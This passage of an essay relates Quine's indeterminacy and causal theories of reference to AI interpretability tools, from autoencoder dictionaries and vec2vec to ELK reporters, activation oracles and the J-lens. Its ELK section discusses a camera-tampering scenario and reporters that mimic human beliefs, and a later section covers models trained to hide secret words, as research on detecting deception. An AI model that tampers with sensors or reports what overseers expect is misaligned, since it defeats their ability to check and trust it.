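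Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen add that people often rely on experts for what their words refer to. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm "a beech", because "beech" refers to the kind of tree that experts call by that name.

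Their argument about language models then goes roughly as follows:

1. Some people argue that a model's words cannot refer, because the model receives only strings of symbols and has no experience of what they stand for.
2. Luke's word refers to Peano although he has no experience of Peano and no true description that picks him out.
3. What connects the word with Peano is its history in Luke's community.
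4. The text that a model learns from has the same kind of history, whether or not the model can find out about it.
5. The model's words can therefore refer too, if it counts as a member of the community that uses them.

Mandelkern and Linzen find the usual objections to models belonging to such a community unconvincing, though they do not claim to have proved that models belong. One objection is that models cannot draw the right inferences from a word. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that language models are good at learning just such connections between words. Another objection is that models lack the intention to refer. If this means an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case counts against requiring it, because he would then refer to Gödel.

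The argument concerns words in a model's output, whereas a feature is an internal state that nobody has used to communicate. One could extend the argument to say that the Golden Gate Bridge feature gets its reference from the words that activate it and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. This is plausible, but the feature's reference would then depend on a history outside the network.

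Putnam's example of water on two planets has a counterpart for networks. Suppose the people of another planet had written the same texts as we have, but about a different bridge. A network trained there in the same way, with the same random starting weights, would end up with the same weights as the network on Earth, but on a causal theory its feature would stand for their bridge. An investigator who read every weight, activation and training text could not tell the two networks apart without knowing who wrote the texts.

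If causal theories are right, then, reading a network's internals is not enough to find out what its features stand for. In practice, an investigator usually knows that a network's training text came from Earth, and Chalmers's interpreter is allowed to use such facts. (Putnam would call the causal theory "just more theory".)

Knowing the history of the word "rabbit" still does not rule out that it refers to rabbit parts, because anyone who introduced the word by pointing at a rabbit was also pointing at its parts. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models' words may have "a great deal of *indeterminacy*" in their reference, but their reason is that models learn from many communities at once. They think the reference of human words is plausibly somewhat indeterminate too.

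### White rabbits

Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that a translator can narrow the choice by studying how words combine. In a simple example of this kind, speakers see a brown rabbit with one white foot and dissent from "white gavagai".

| "gavagai" | "white" | Expected response to "white gavagai" |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | white | dissent |
| undetached rabbit part | white | assent, because the foot is white |
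| undetached rabbit part | part of a white rabbit | dissent |

The speakers' dissent rules out the second row, and the third row fits their answers by changing the translation of "white". But suppose the speakers also have a word for feet, and agree that this rabbit has a white foot. The foot is not part of a white rabbit, so "white" has to mean white here. The translator can say that "white" has one meaning when combined with "gavagai" and another when combined with the word for feet.

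Identity makes the translator's task harder still. Speakers who agree that this gavagai is the same as that gavagai will apply the same predicates to both. If "is the same as" means "belongs to the same rabbit as", then every predicate they combine with "gavagai" has to be true of all of a rabbit's parts or none of them. For example, "has a torn ear" has to mean "belongs to a rabbit with a torn ear".

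Hookway's and Richard's replies allow such adjustments. Evans would object that speakers who learn "white" from paper and huts can apply it to rabbits without another lesson. He would say that a theory that gives "white" one meaning explains this better than a theory that gives it two.

Rabbit stages are a more serious rival than rabbit parts because some philosophers, including Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, have argued that ordinary words refer to stages. A stage exists only for an instant, so it cannot itself hop across a field. On this view, called stage theory, "this rabbit will hop" is true if the present stage has a suitably related later stage that hops. This gives a systematic translation of tensed predicates, instead of a separate adjustment for each one. Counting is more awkward because one rabbit crossing a field involves a great many stages, and a stage theorist has to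 explain why "one" is the right answer.

To use Evans's argument on a network, an investigator needs features that combine. A "rabbit" feature active on a line break isn't yet part of a sentence that could be true or false. Chalmers makes a related point about features for "kill" and "humans": both could be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The investigator could look for a "white" feature and see whether it has the same effects with "rabbit", "foot" and "paper". If it does, the translation that gives "white" two meanings has to assign both to one internal state. As with "mine" in the Othello network, a follower of Quine can reply that one state may have both meanings.

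It is also possible that she would find separate features for white animals and white paper. That might depend less on the network than on the size of the dictionary she used.

### Different dictionaries for one model

Someone studying a network has to divide its activations into features, just as Quine's linguist has to divide speech into words before she can translate them. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of about a million features. It split into two more specific features in a dictionary of four million, and into eleven in one of 34 million. The smallest dictionary also has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel.

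Patrick Leask and colleagues examined such differences in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some added information the smaller dictionary had missed, and others could replace features it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many of those directions into simpler parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that a larger dictionary does not simply reveal the smallest units of meaning.

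Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one experiment on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. The type of autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues used learned more consistent features than a newer type. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a full list of the features that a model really uses.

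Most of these differences are not yet cases of Quine's indeterminacy, because his rival manuals fit all the evidence, while each of these dictionaries leaves some of it out. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Claude could name every London borough, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. When one dictionary lacks a feature that another contains, an investigator can add it.

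The two descriptions of Einstein are closer to Quine's rival translations. If the "Einstein" direction is exactly the sum of the "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" directions, then amplifying "Einstein" changes the activations and the output in the same way as amplifying the other three by the same amount. Two investigators could then credit the model with different concepts, and no intervention on that direction would show who is right. They could check whether later layers respond to the three parts separately, as the Othello researchers could ask what later layers did with "mine". If some later units respond to "Germany" without the others, that is a reason to prefer the three-part description.

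Investigators can also avoid choosing a dictionary by studying the network's own hidden units, or neurons, which are the same for everyone. Templeton and colleagues found neurons less promising than features. For 82 per cent of the features they compared, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In a random sample, the neurons also seemed harder to interpret than the features and typically responded to several unrelated things.

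The usual explanation of such neurons is superposition, the packing of many features into fewer units. In an informal essay of October 2026, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that a neuron more often starts with one main job and extends it during training (described in Henry 2026, *Three Ideas and a Black Box*). For example, a neuron that responds to the letters "iy" may come to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". By his preliminary count, which depends on where he sets a threshold, about 90 per cent of the neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

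If Cammarata is right, investigators could agree on which units to label but would still have to decide how broad each label should be. An investigator who calls the neuron "iy" is labeling it by how it started, as a teleological theory might recommend. Someone who labels it by what activates it now would need a label that also covers "do it yourself".

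## Translating between two models without a dictionary

People chose labels such as "rabbit" and "Golden Gate Bridge" by reading the texts that activated a feature. A program can translate the states of one network into those of another without English labels or examples of matching states. Such a program has less evidence than Quine's linguist, who can see the rabbit when a speaker says "Gavagai".

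In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program of this kind, called vec2vec, for text encoders. A text encoder is a network that turns a passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Most of the encoders they tested use 768 numbers. The 50th number in one encoder's list has no particular connection with the 50th in another's, so two encoders can give the same passage completely different vectors.

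### How vec2vec learns

Suppose vec2vec has to translate vectors from an encoder called Granite into vectors from one called GTR. It receives a million vectors from each encoder, but never the passages they encode. The two sets come from different passages, so no Granite vector has a matching GTR vector.

Vec2vec is a neural network that converts either encoder's vectors into a shared intermediate form, and converts that form into vectors for either encoder. Its training favours translations that meet four conditions:

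1. Translated vectors resemble real ones. Auxiliary networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translations from real GTR vectors, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that they can't tell apart. Other discriminators do the same for the intermediate form.
2. A Granite vector that goes into the intermediate form and straight back comes out almost unchanged.
3. A Granite vector that goes all the way to GTR and back also comes out almost unchanged.
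4. Translation preserves the pattern of similarities among vectors.

A dictionary that translated "dog" as "chat", the French for "cat", and "chat" as "dog" would be wrong but would still pass the round-trip test. If it translated "puppy" correctly as "chiot", though, it would not preserve similarities, because "dog" is closer in meaning to "puppy" than "chat" is to "chiot". When the researchers left out either the similarity condition or the round trip, vec2vec's accuracy for one pair of encoders fell from 91 per cent to zero.

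### Where it succeeds and fails

The researchers trained vec2vec on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, then tested it on new passages. They counted a translation from Granite to GTR as correct if, among GTR's own vectors for 8,192 passages (800 for tweets), the one closest to the translation was the vector for the same passage.

| Translation | Passages like those in training | Tweets | Medical records |
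|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| E5 to GTR | 82% | 80% | 1% |

Without translation, none of these pairs did better than chance. Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, are built on the same earlier model, BERT. Their vectors matched one another almost perfectly without translation, so translating between those three is a weak test.

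On passages like those in training, the average cosine similarity between a translation and the correct vector ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the encoders. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The translations also kept some of the content. When another program turned translated vectors back into rough English, its output revealed information about up to 80 per cent of a sample of 50 emails for some pairs of encoders.

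Vec2vec did much worse with CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images. Accuracy was 72 per cent from CLIP to Granite but zero from GTE to CLIP. Vec2vec also needs plenty of data. With 10,000 GTE vectors instead of a million, accuracy from GTE to GTR was 1 per cent, but with 50,000 it was 81 per cent.

Training was also unreliable. For two unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs with different random starting weights reached 80 per cent accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. Jha and colleagues therefore used the best of several runs. A translator without an answer key would need another way to recognise a good run.

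Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, describes a simpler method that provides one:

1. Sort each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters, and treat the centre of each cluster as a landmark.
2. Measure how similar each landmark is to every other landmark of the same encoder. Then look for the pairing of the two encoders' landmarks that makes these similarities agree best.
3. Repeat this with new clusters, and use all the landmarks to pair up individual vectors roughly.
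4. Find the rotation that best carries one encoder's vectors onto their rough partners, then improve it by translating, pairing and fitting again.

Dar's program makes 30 attempts at pairing the landmarks and keeps the one with the best agreement, which it can calculate without being given the right answer. Its accuracy was between 96 and 100 per cent for all 20 translations among the five text encoders. The program used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes between one and seven days on a graphics chip. One pair of encoders needed 30 clusters, because the program often produced a worse map with 20.

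Dar's result also removes a doubt about vec2vec. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can match any algorithm with any network, and vec2vec is flexible. Dar's map is linear and close to a pure rotation, so it can't work as a lookup table, and it succeeds on passages that weren't used to fit it.

### Matching by distances

Distances can determine a translation. Suppose, for example, that one system has three states, A, B and C, and another has X, Y and Z.

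| Distance | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A to B | Y to Z |
| 4 | B to C | X to Z |
| 5 | A to C | X to Y |

The distances 3 and 4 are both measured from B in the first system and from Z in the second. So B corresponds to Z, A to Y and C to X, and no other pairing preserves the distances. If all three distances were equal, all six possible pairings would preserve them.

There are as many ways to match a system with a copy of itself as there are ways to rearrange the system without changing its structure. The number therefore depends on what counts as structure. Suppose someone copies the modulo 113 network and shuffles the names of the copy's tokens, and a translator has to match the tokens up again. If she compares only the sums that the two networks accept, she will find 112 ways to match them.

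She can narrow these down by comparing how far apart each network places its numbers. Pairing every number with its double preserves the sums but not the distances, because the network doesn't place 2 and 4 as far apart as 1 and 2. If the numbers lay exactly on their circles, only the correct pairing and its mirror image, out of all 112, would preserve the distances. The mirror image pairs 3 with 110, 4 with 109 and so on.

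Text seems to have much less symmetry than this. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair 20 landmarks with 20 others, yet Dar's program usually finds a pairing good enough to lead to the correct translation.

### Churchland's spaces and Fodor and Lepore's objection

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of translation long before vec2vec. Paul Churchland defended state-space semantics, on which a brain state gets its meaning from its position among other possible states. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2006) notes that a 1979 model of the cerebellum, in which neural networks were described as "geometrical objects", foreshadowed many of his arguments. *Neurosemantics* (Churchland, 2007) argues that concepts are points, regions or paths in spaces of neural activation, and that a theory of meaning has to explain how to map one person's concepts onto another's.

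Churchland illustrated the idea with faces. Each face has a position in a space whose dimensions are features such as nose width, and faces that look alike are close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two people's concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same things, and whether they do is another question about sameness of meaning. Brains also differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect, so nobody can match one person's neurons one-to-one with another's.

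Laakso and Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998; fuller version published in 2000) that one can compare distances without identifying any dimensions. They showed two networks the same stimuli, measured the distance between every pair of activation patterns within each network, and then correlated the two sets of distances. The result does not depend on how either network's activation space is rotated, reflected or scaled, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

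Laakso and Cottrell tested this on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave each network the samples in one of four formats, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three formats encoded measurements of light at 12 wavelengths, and the fourth numbered the samples from 1 to 627 in an order that grouped them by colour.

Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that used the same format and above 0.8 between networks that used different formats for the light measurements, though the inputs in those formats were already fairly similar. In another experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 with others that used the same format. Their correlation with the light measurements was only 0.232, so they weren't just copying the input. But networks that received light measurements had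 a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that received numbered samples, a result Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

Laakso and Cottrell still needed a kind of dictionary: they labelled each activation pattern with the stimulus that produced it, so they knew which patterns to compare. Neuroscientists compare the brains of different species in the same way, as Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini did with monkeys and people responding to the same stimuli. Vec2vec and Dar's program have to discover the pairs without such labels.

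Fodor and Lepore (1999) were not persuaded by the comparison of distances. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, they argue that Churchland confused a space whose dimensions are neurons with one whose dimensions are properties we think things have. Suppose you and I agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also think rocks are more animate than turtles. Our concepts of a rock match on the dimensions we share, but it would be odd to call them similar.

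This example works against Churchland's suggestion that one can fit a smaller space inside a larger one and compare only the part they share. It is less effective against a comparison of all the distances, which would show that your concept of a rock was unusually close to your concepts of animals.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Vec2vec's translations are open to this objection because they are only similar to the correct vectors. A translation passes the test if it is closer to the correct passage than to the other 8,191, and probably few of those differ from the correct passage by only a word such as "not".

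According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Calvo Garzon also objected in 2003 that two people's activation patterns for "grandmother" are bound to differ greatly, because they know different facts about different grandmothers. Jha and colleagues' encoders were trained on different collections of text, and most translations between them succeeded, so translation can work despite some differences of this sort. But two large collections of text probably overlap more than two people's knowledge of their own grandmothers does.

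### Do networks converge?

Translation by distances works only if the two systems arrange things in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues gathered earlier evidence that neural networks do this, and called the idea the "Platonic representation hypothesis". Dar describes it as the claim that well-trained networks with different designs come to share a geometry that reflects the structure of the data. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, which says that a program can learn to translate between two such networks without any paired examples.

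The experiments with vec2vec and Dar's program are good evidence for the stronger version, at least for text encoders. Most of these encoders are small and have similar purposes, but vec2vec also translated between GTE and a version of Qwen with about 37 times as many parameters. Out of 1,024 passages, it matched 92 per cent in one direction and 88 per cent in the other.

The results with CLIP and medical records count against a broader claim that all capable networks share one geometry, but less strongly than they seem to, because vec2vec can fail to find a map that exists. In translating from E5 to GTR, for example, vec2vec reached 82 per cent, while Dar's program reached 96 per cent.

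Similar distances also don't show that two systems work in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that comparing brains with networks by their distances can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. This matters to someone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers, but less to someone who only wants to translate its states.

### What a unique translation would settle

The vectors in these experiments represent whole passages, so the results bear more directly on Quine's conjecture about whole sentences than on his claim about words. Vec2vec supports the objection that two conflicting manuals might not both preserve the links among sentences, because similarities among passages were nearly enough on their own to find the translation. This doesn't prove that only one translation fits, because the researchers checked whether their programs found the expected match and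 did not search for other maps that fit equally well.

Suppose someone proved that only one mapping between a speaker's states and ours preserves their structure. "Gavagai" would then go with "rabbit" or with "undetached rabbit part", but not with both, because the two English expressions have different positions among our states. A follower of Quine could reply that distances between states are facts about wiring, and that a manual that ignores them might still fit everything the speaker is disposed to say. But Quine set wiring aside because it is peculiar to each speaker, and that reason doesn't apply to a structure that differently built systems share. If speakers share such a structure, a translator has a good reason to preserve it.

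Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues draw a similar lesson from "gavagai" in *Concept Alignment* (2024). They argue that people should judge mutual understanding with an AI system by whether they and the system share a conceptual structure, not just by how the system uses language. They also warn that matching representations don't guarantee that a model uses its concepts as people do.

Even a unique mapping between two systems doesn't determine what either is about. Suppose the translator has matched the modulo 113 network with its copy and somehow ruled out the mirror image. She can still use the doubled reading for both networks, so that "3" stands for 6. The matching, the sums and the distances all stay the same. Putnam's permutations can likewise reinterpret the terms of any two languages together. The networks trained on two planets also match perfectly, though on a causal theory their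 features stand for different bridges.

Whether a unique mapping would settle what another system's words refer to depends on what reference is. For Quine, as George reads him, a claim about reference only pairs someone else's words with ours, so a unique mapping onto our language would answer every question about reference. If reference is a relation between words and things, as Lewis thinks, we would still need to know what fixes that relation, and mapping more systems onto one another wouldn't show that.

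The question of which interpretation is correct would arise for our own words even if there were no other systems to translate. Suppose every system, including ours, maps uniquely onto all the others, and someone suggests that they all use each numeral for twice its usual number, so that "3" stands for 6. She has to use our word "6" to say this, and on her own suggestion that word stands for 12. If she reinterprets all our words in the same way, the sentence "'3' stands for 3" is still true. A causal theorist could still say that one interpretation is correct because of how people came to use number words, but that argument would rely on the words' history rather than on the mapping.

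## Reporters trained to put a model's internal states into English

One way to put a network's states into English is to train a second model to answer questions about the network's activations. Programs such as vec2vec only map one network's states onto another's. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how training a model to answer such questions could produce one that gives false answers, despite having full access to the activations from the start.

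### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates the vault's defences in ways too complicated for its owners to follow. A network called the predictor takes the latest video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it.

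The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the fake picture correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, which receives everything the predictor has computed and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge for themselves. For example, they could let a weaker AI system run the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious.

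Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video, and reports that.

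They give the same answers in every training case, so they get the same score. Only the direct translator would report a theft that the camera doesn't show.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is a translation problem, but the trainers cannot see whether the diamond is there in the cases they most want to know about, whereas Quine's linguist can see the rabbit. *ELK Thought Dump* makes a similar comparison with the philosophers' radical interpreter, who could use the physical facts if necessary.

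### Sixteen reporters

Suppose the predictor has only three yes-or-no variables: whether the diamond is present, whether the camera shows it, and whether the alarm is on. People can label the four states in which the camera correctly shows whether the diamond is present.

| Diamond present | Camera shows diamond | Alarm on | Human label | Reporter that reports the diamond | Reporter that reports the camera | Reporter that uses the diamond if the alarm is on, and the camera if not |
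|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | none | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | none | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | none | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | none | no | yes | yes |

A reporter can answer yes or no in each of the four unlabelled states, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 reporters fit all the labels.

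Access to the internals makes a correct reporter possible. A reporter that received only the camera variable could fit the labels only by reporting the camera. With all three variables, 15 more reporters fit the labels, and one of them is correct. A preference for simple reporters would exclude the one in the last column, but it would not decide between the diamond and the camera, because reporting either takes only one variable.

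The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator. One proposal was to penalise reporters that depend on too many parts of the predictor. Another was to train a reporter to be useful to another AI system. The Center's *ELK prize results* groups the main proposals by the counterexamples to them.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a consistent case in which it would fail, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee an honest reporter, not that training would usually produce a dishonest one. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly.

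The 16 reporters are not like Quine's rival manuals, because they disagree about something that anyone could check by opening the vault. (A permutation that reinterpreted "diamond", "vault" and every other word together would not change any reporter's answers.)

An investigator could also use the predictor's structure to tell the variables apart. When nobody has tampered with the camera, changing the diamond variable from yes to no should also change the camera variable, but changing the camera variable should not change the diamond variable. But the training described so far scores a reporter only on its answers, so this evidence doesn't affect which reporter the training produces.

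### Cheap truth

Suppose the trainers could guarantee that the reporter always translated and never simulated a person. It would have a dictionary pairing each English word with some part of the predictor, and would answer yes when a sentence was true under that dictionary. The trainers would still have a problem, because training would favour whatever dictionary made the teacher's answers true.

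Model-theoretic truth is truth under a chosen interpretation. It is easy to achieve because many interpretations can make the same sentences true. In the vault, pairing "the diamond is there" with the camera variable makes all four human labels true. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, but the camera still shows it, the alarm is off, and the teacher mistakenly says yes. Adding this label rules out eight of the 16 reporters, including the one that reports whether the diamond is there, while the camera pairing still fits every label.

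A large predictor also allows scrambled interpretations. One might pair "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs, which could fit the training labels if that representation happened to be active in the right cases. More labels would expose many such coincidences, since few things in the world behave exactly alike. But a scrambled interpretation would also pass some new tests, because an interpretation that makes some answers true also makes everything that follows logically from them true.

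A reporter could even choose a new interpretation of the predictor's variables for each answer. It would first work out what the teacher would say, then look for an interpretation that made that answer true. If the teacher would say yes because of a fake video, the reporter could take "the diamond is there" to mean that the camera shows it. If a nervous teacher would say no because the alarm was ringing, the reporter could take the same sentence to mean that the alarm is off. Each answer would be true on its own interpretation, but it wouldn't tell the owners whether the diamond was there.

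Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem makes this possibility less far-fetched than it sounds, because it implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the interpretation can be built from the parts of a particular finite network, but a network with many variables offers many possible interpretations to fit a few yes-or-no answers. A better objection is that the procedure involves unnecessary computation. Once a reporter has worked out what the teacher would say, it can output that answer directly, so training that rewarded short calculations would probably favour the human simulator.

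The trainers need a limit on interpretation besides truth, like the one Lewis wanted in his reply to Putnam, but in a form they can build into training.

### Experts and history

Researchers could train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts. They would ask it about a part of the predictor and compare its answer with what the experts had concluded by applying their tools to that part. They would start with small parts and work up to questions about the diamond. A reporter that called the camera variable "diamond" would then score worse, because the experts could have found the difference by intervening.

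This would make the reporter's score depend on the predictor's structure, which is an improvement. But experts cannot yet explain most of a large network, and the reporter would learn to copy their systematic mistakes. The experts might also add little. If the right interpretation of a predictor is simple, training that favors simple reporters might find it without them. If it is very complicated, people will struggle to tell whether the experts have found structure in the predictor or invented it, as happened when Sutter and colleagues applied their most flexible alignment maps to networks with random weights.

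The trainers could also follow each representation through the predictor's training, labelling it when it first appeared and revising the label as it changed. If they knew that the next batch of data would teach the predictor to recognise cats, they could watch for a new cat circuit. An early version of the predictor might be simple enough to understand completely, and they could try to keep understanding it as it grew. This resembles the causal theory of names, on which the history of the name "Peano" helps determine whom it refers to.

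A record of training would help rule out scrambled interpretations, since a representation that appeared when eggs first appeared in the data probably doesn't stand for diamonds. It would help less in telling whether a representation stands for the diamond or for what the camera shows. If the early training data included no tampering, the predictor would need only one variable for both, and that variable might split in two when tampering appeared. The record would show that the two new variables had the same origin, but not which should keep the label "diamond". A sudden reorganisation of the predictor's concepts could also prevent the record from linking later concepts to earlier ones.

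Experts and records cannot supply English words for distinctions that English does not make. In 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, an owner could have asked only whether the jade was still in the vault. If a thief had swapped one mineral for the other, the correct answer would still have been "yes", and the owner would not have learned of the theft.

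### LatentQA

Researchers have since trained language models to do much the same job as the reporter. One method, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is called LatentQA:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, together with questions and answers about it. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?"
2. The researchers give the instruction to the target model, the one they want to interpret, and record its activations.
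3. They train another model, the verbaliser, to give the written answers when it receives the questions and the activations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the commercial model writes both the instructions and the English answers. The answers therefore describe what the instructions were supposed to produce in the activations, which the commercial model has not examined. If the target model misunderstood an instruction, the verbaliser would still learn the intended description.

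*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LatentQA verbalisers report anything about the target model beyond the text it has read. The researchers asked six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser for Llama averaged 64 per cent, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. For another model, Ministral, the verbaliser scored 61 per cent and the ordinary copy 68 per cent. The researchers also showed that a program could reconstruct much of the text from the activations, so a verbaliser could recover the text and answer from its own knowledge.

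To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues made up people, along with their countries, foods and games, and trained one model or both on these facts.

| Who had learned the invented facts | Verbaliser's accuracy on six kinds of fact |
|---|---|
| Target model only | 0% on all six |
| Both models | 15–33% |
| Verbaliser only | 12–45% |

The last row is the most worrying, because the verbaliser gave correct answers that relied on information the target model lacked. Some were probably lucky guesses, since each kind of fact in the experiments behind the last two rows had at most ten possible answers, and guessing would be right about a tenth of the time or more. Even so, the answers did not come from the target. The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence against the method, because the verbaliser would have needed to produce names it had never encountered.

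### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. The training used Pan and colleagues' questions and added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a film review was positive. The verbaliser also had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations it received. The answers to this last task come from existing text, so nobody has to decide what the activations mean. But the task teaches a verbaliser to recover text, which is different from interpreting it.

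They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, it found hidden instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. In one of the three such tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

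The secret words are good evidence that an oracle can report something from its target, because they did not appear in the prompts and the oracle had never received activations from models trained to keep secrets. Karvonen and colleagues also used invented people, but gave them random combinations of ordinary attributes, such as a liking for pizza. From a person's name alone, oracles for open models got about 14 per cent of the attributes right, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. This is a fairer test than one with invented words, because the oracle's vocabulary already includes the words for the attributes and it needs to get only the combination from the target.

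The researchers warn that oracles often guess wrongly and usually give an answer even when they have little basis for one. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in the secret-word task. The best was to have an auditor list the possible answers and the oracle score each one, which also raised accuracy for all four oracles tested. This works only if the auditor can think of the right answer beforehand, so more of the English comes from the auditor. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in an activation without the oracle naming it, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is not reliable evidence that the concept is absent.

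In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. A good score does not require the description to use English words correctly, since two models that consistently swapped "cat" and "dog" would still score well. The same is true of vec2vec's round-trip test.

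These descriptions are in recognisable English because both models start as copies of the target and, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), first learn from descriptions written by a teacher model. Later training improves the rebuilt activations, but *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that it does not make false claims about the target's input any rarer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from a related system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better.

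### The J-lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that does not need a trained verbaliser. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which works as follows:

1. For an activation h in some layer, calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the model's final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian.
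2. Average the matrices over many positions in 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply h by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's own last step, which converts a final-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading.

The averaging removes effects specific to one text. A reading therefore lists words that the state tends to make the model produce at some point, though not necessarily next. Anthropic describes the aim as finding what Claude "could talk about, if asked". The English comes from the target model's own output vocabulary, and nobody writes a description for the method to imitate.

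The researchers tested these readings by swapping words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and 0.5 of the "ant" direction. The swap gives it 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and leaves the rest unchanged. Swapping "spider" with "ant" in this way changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

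The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8".

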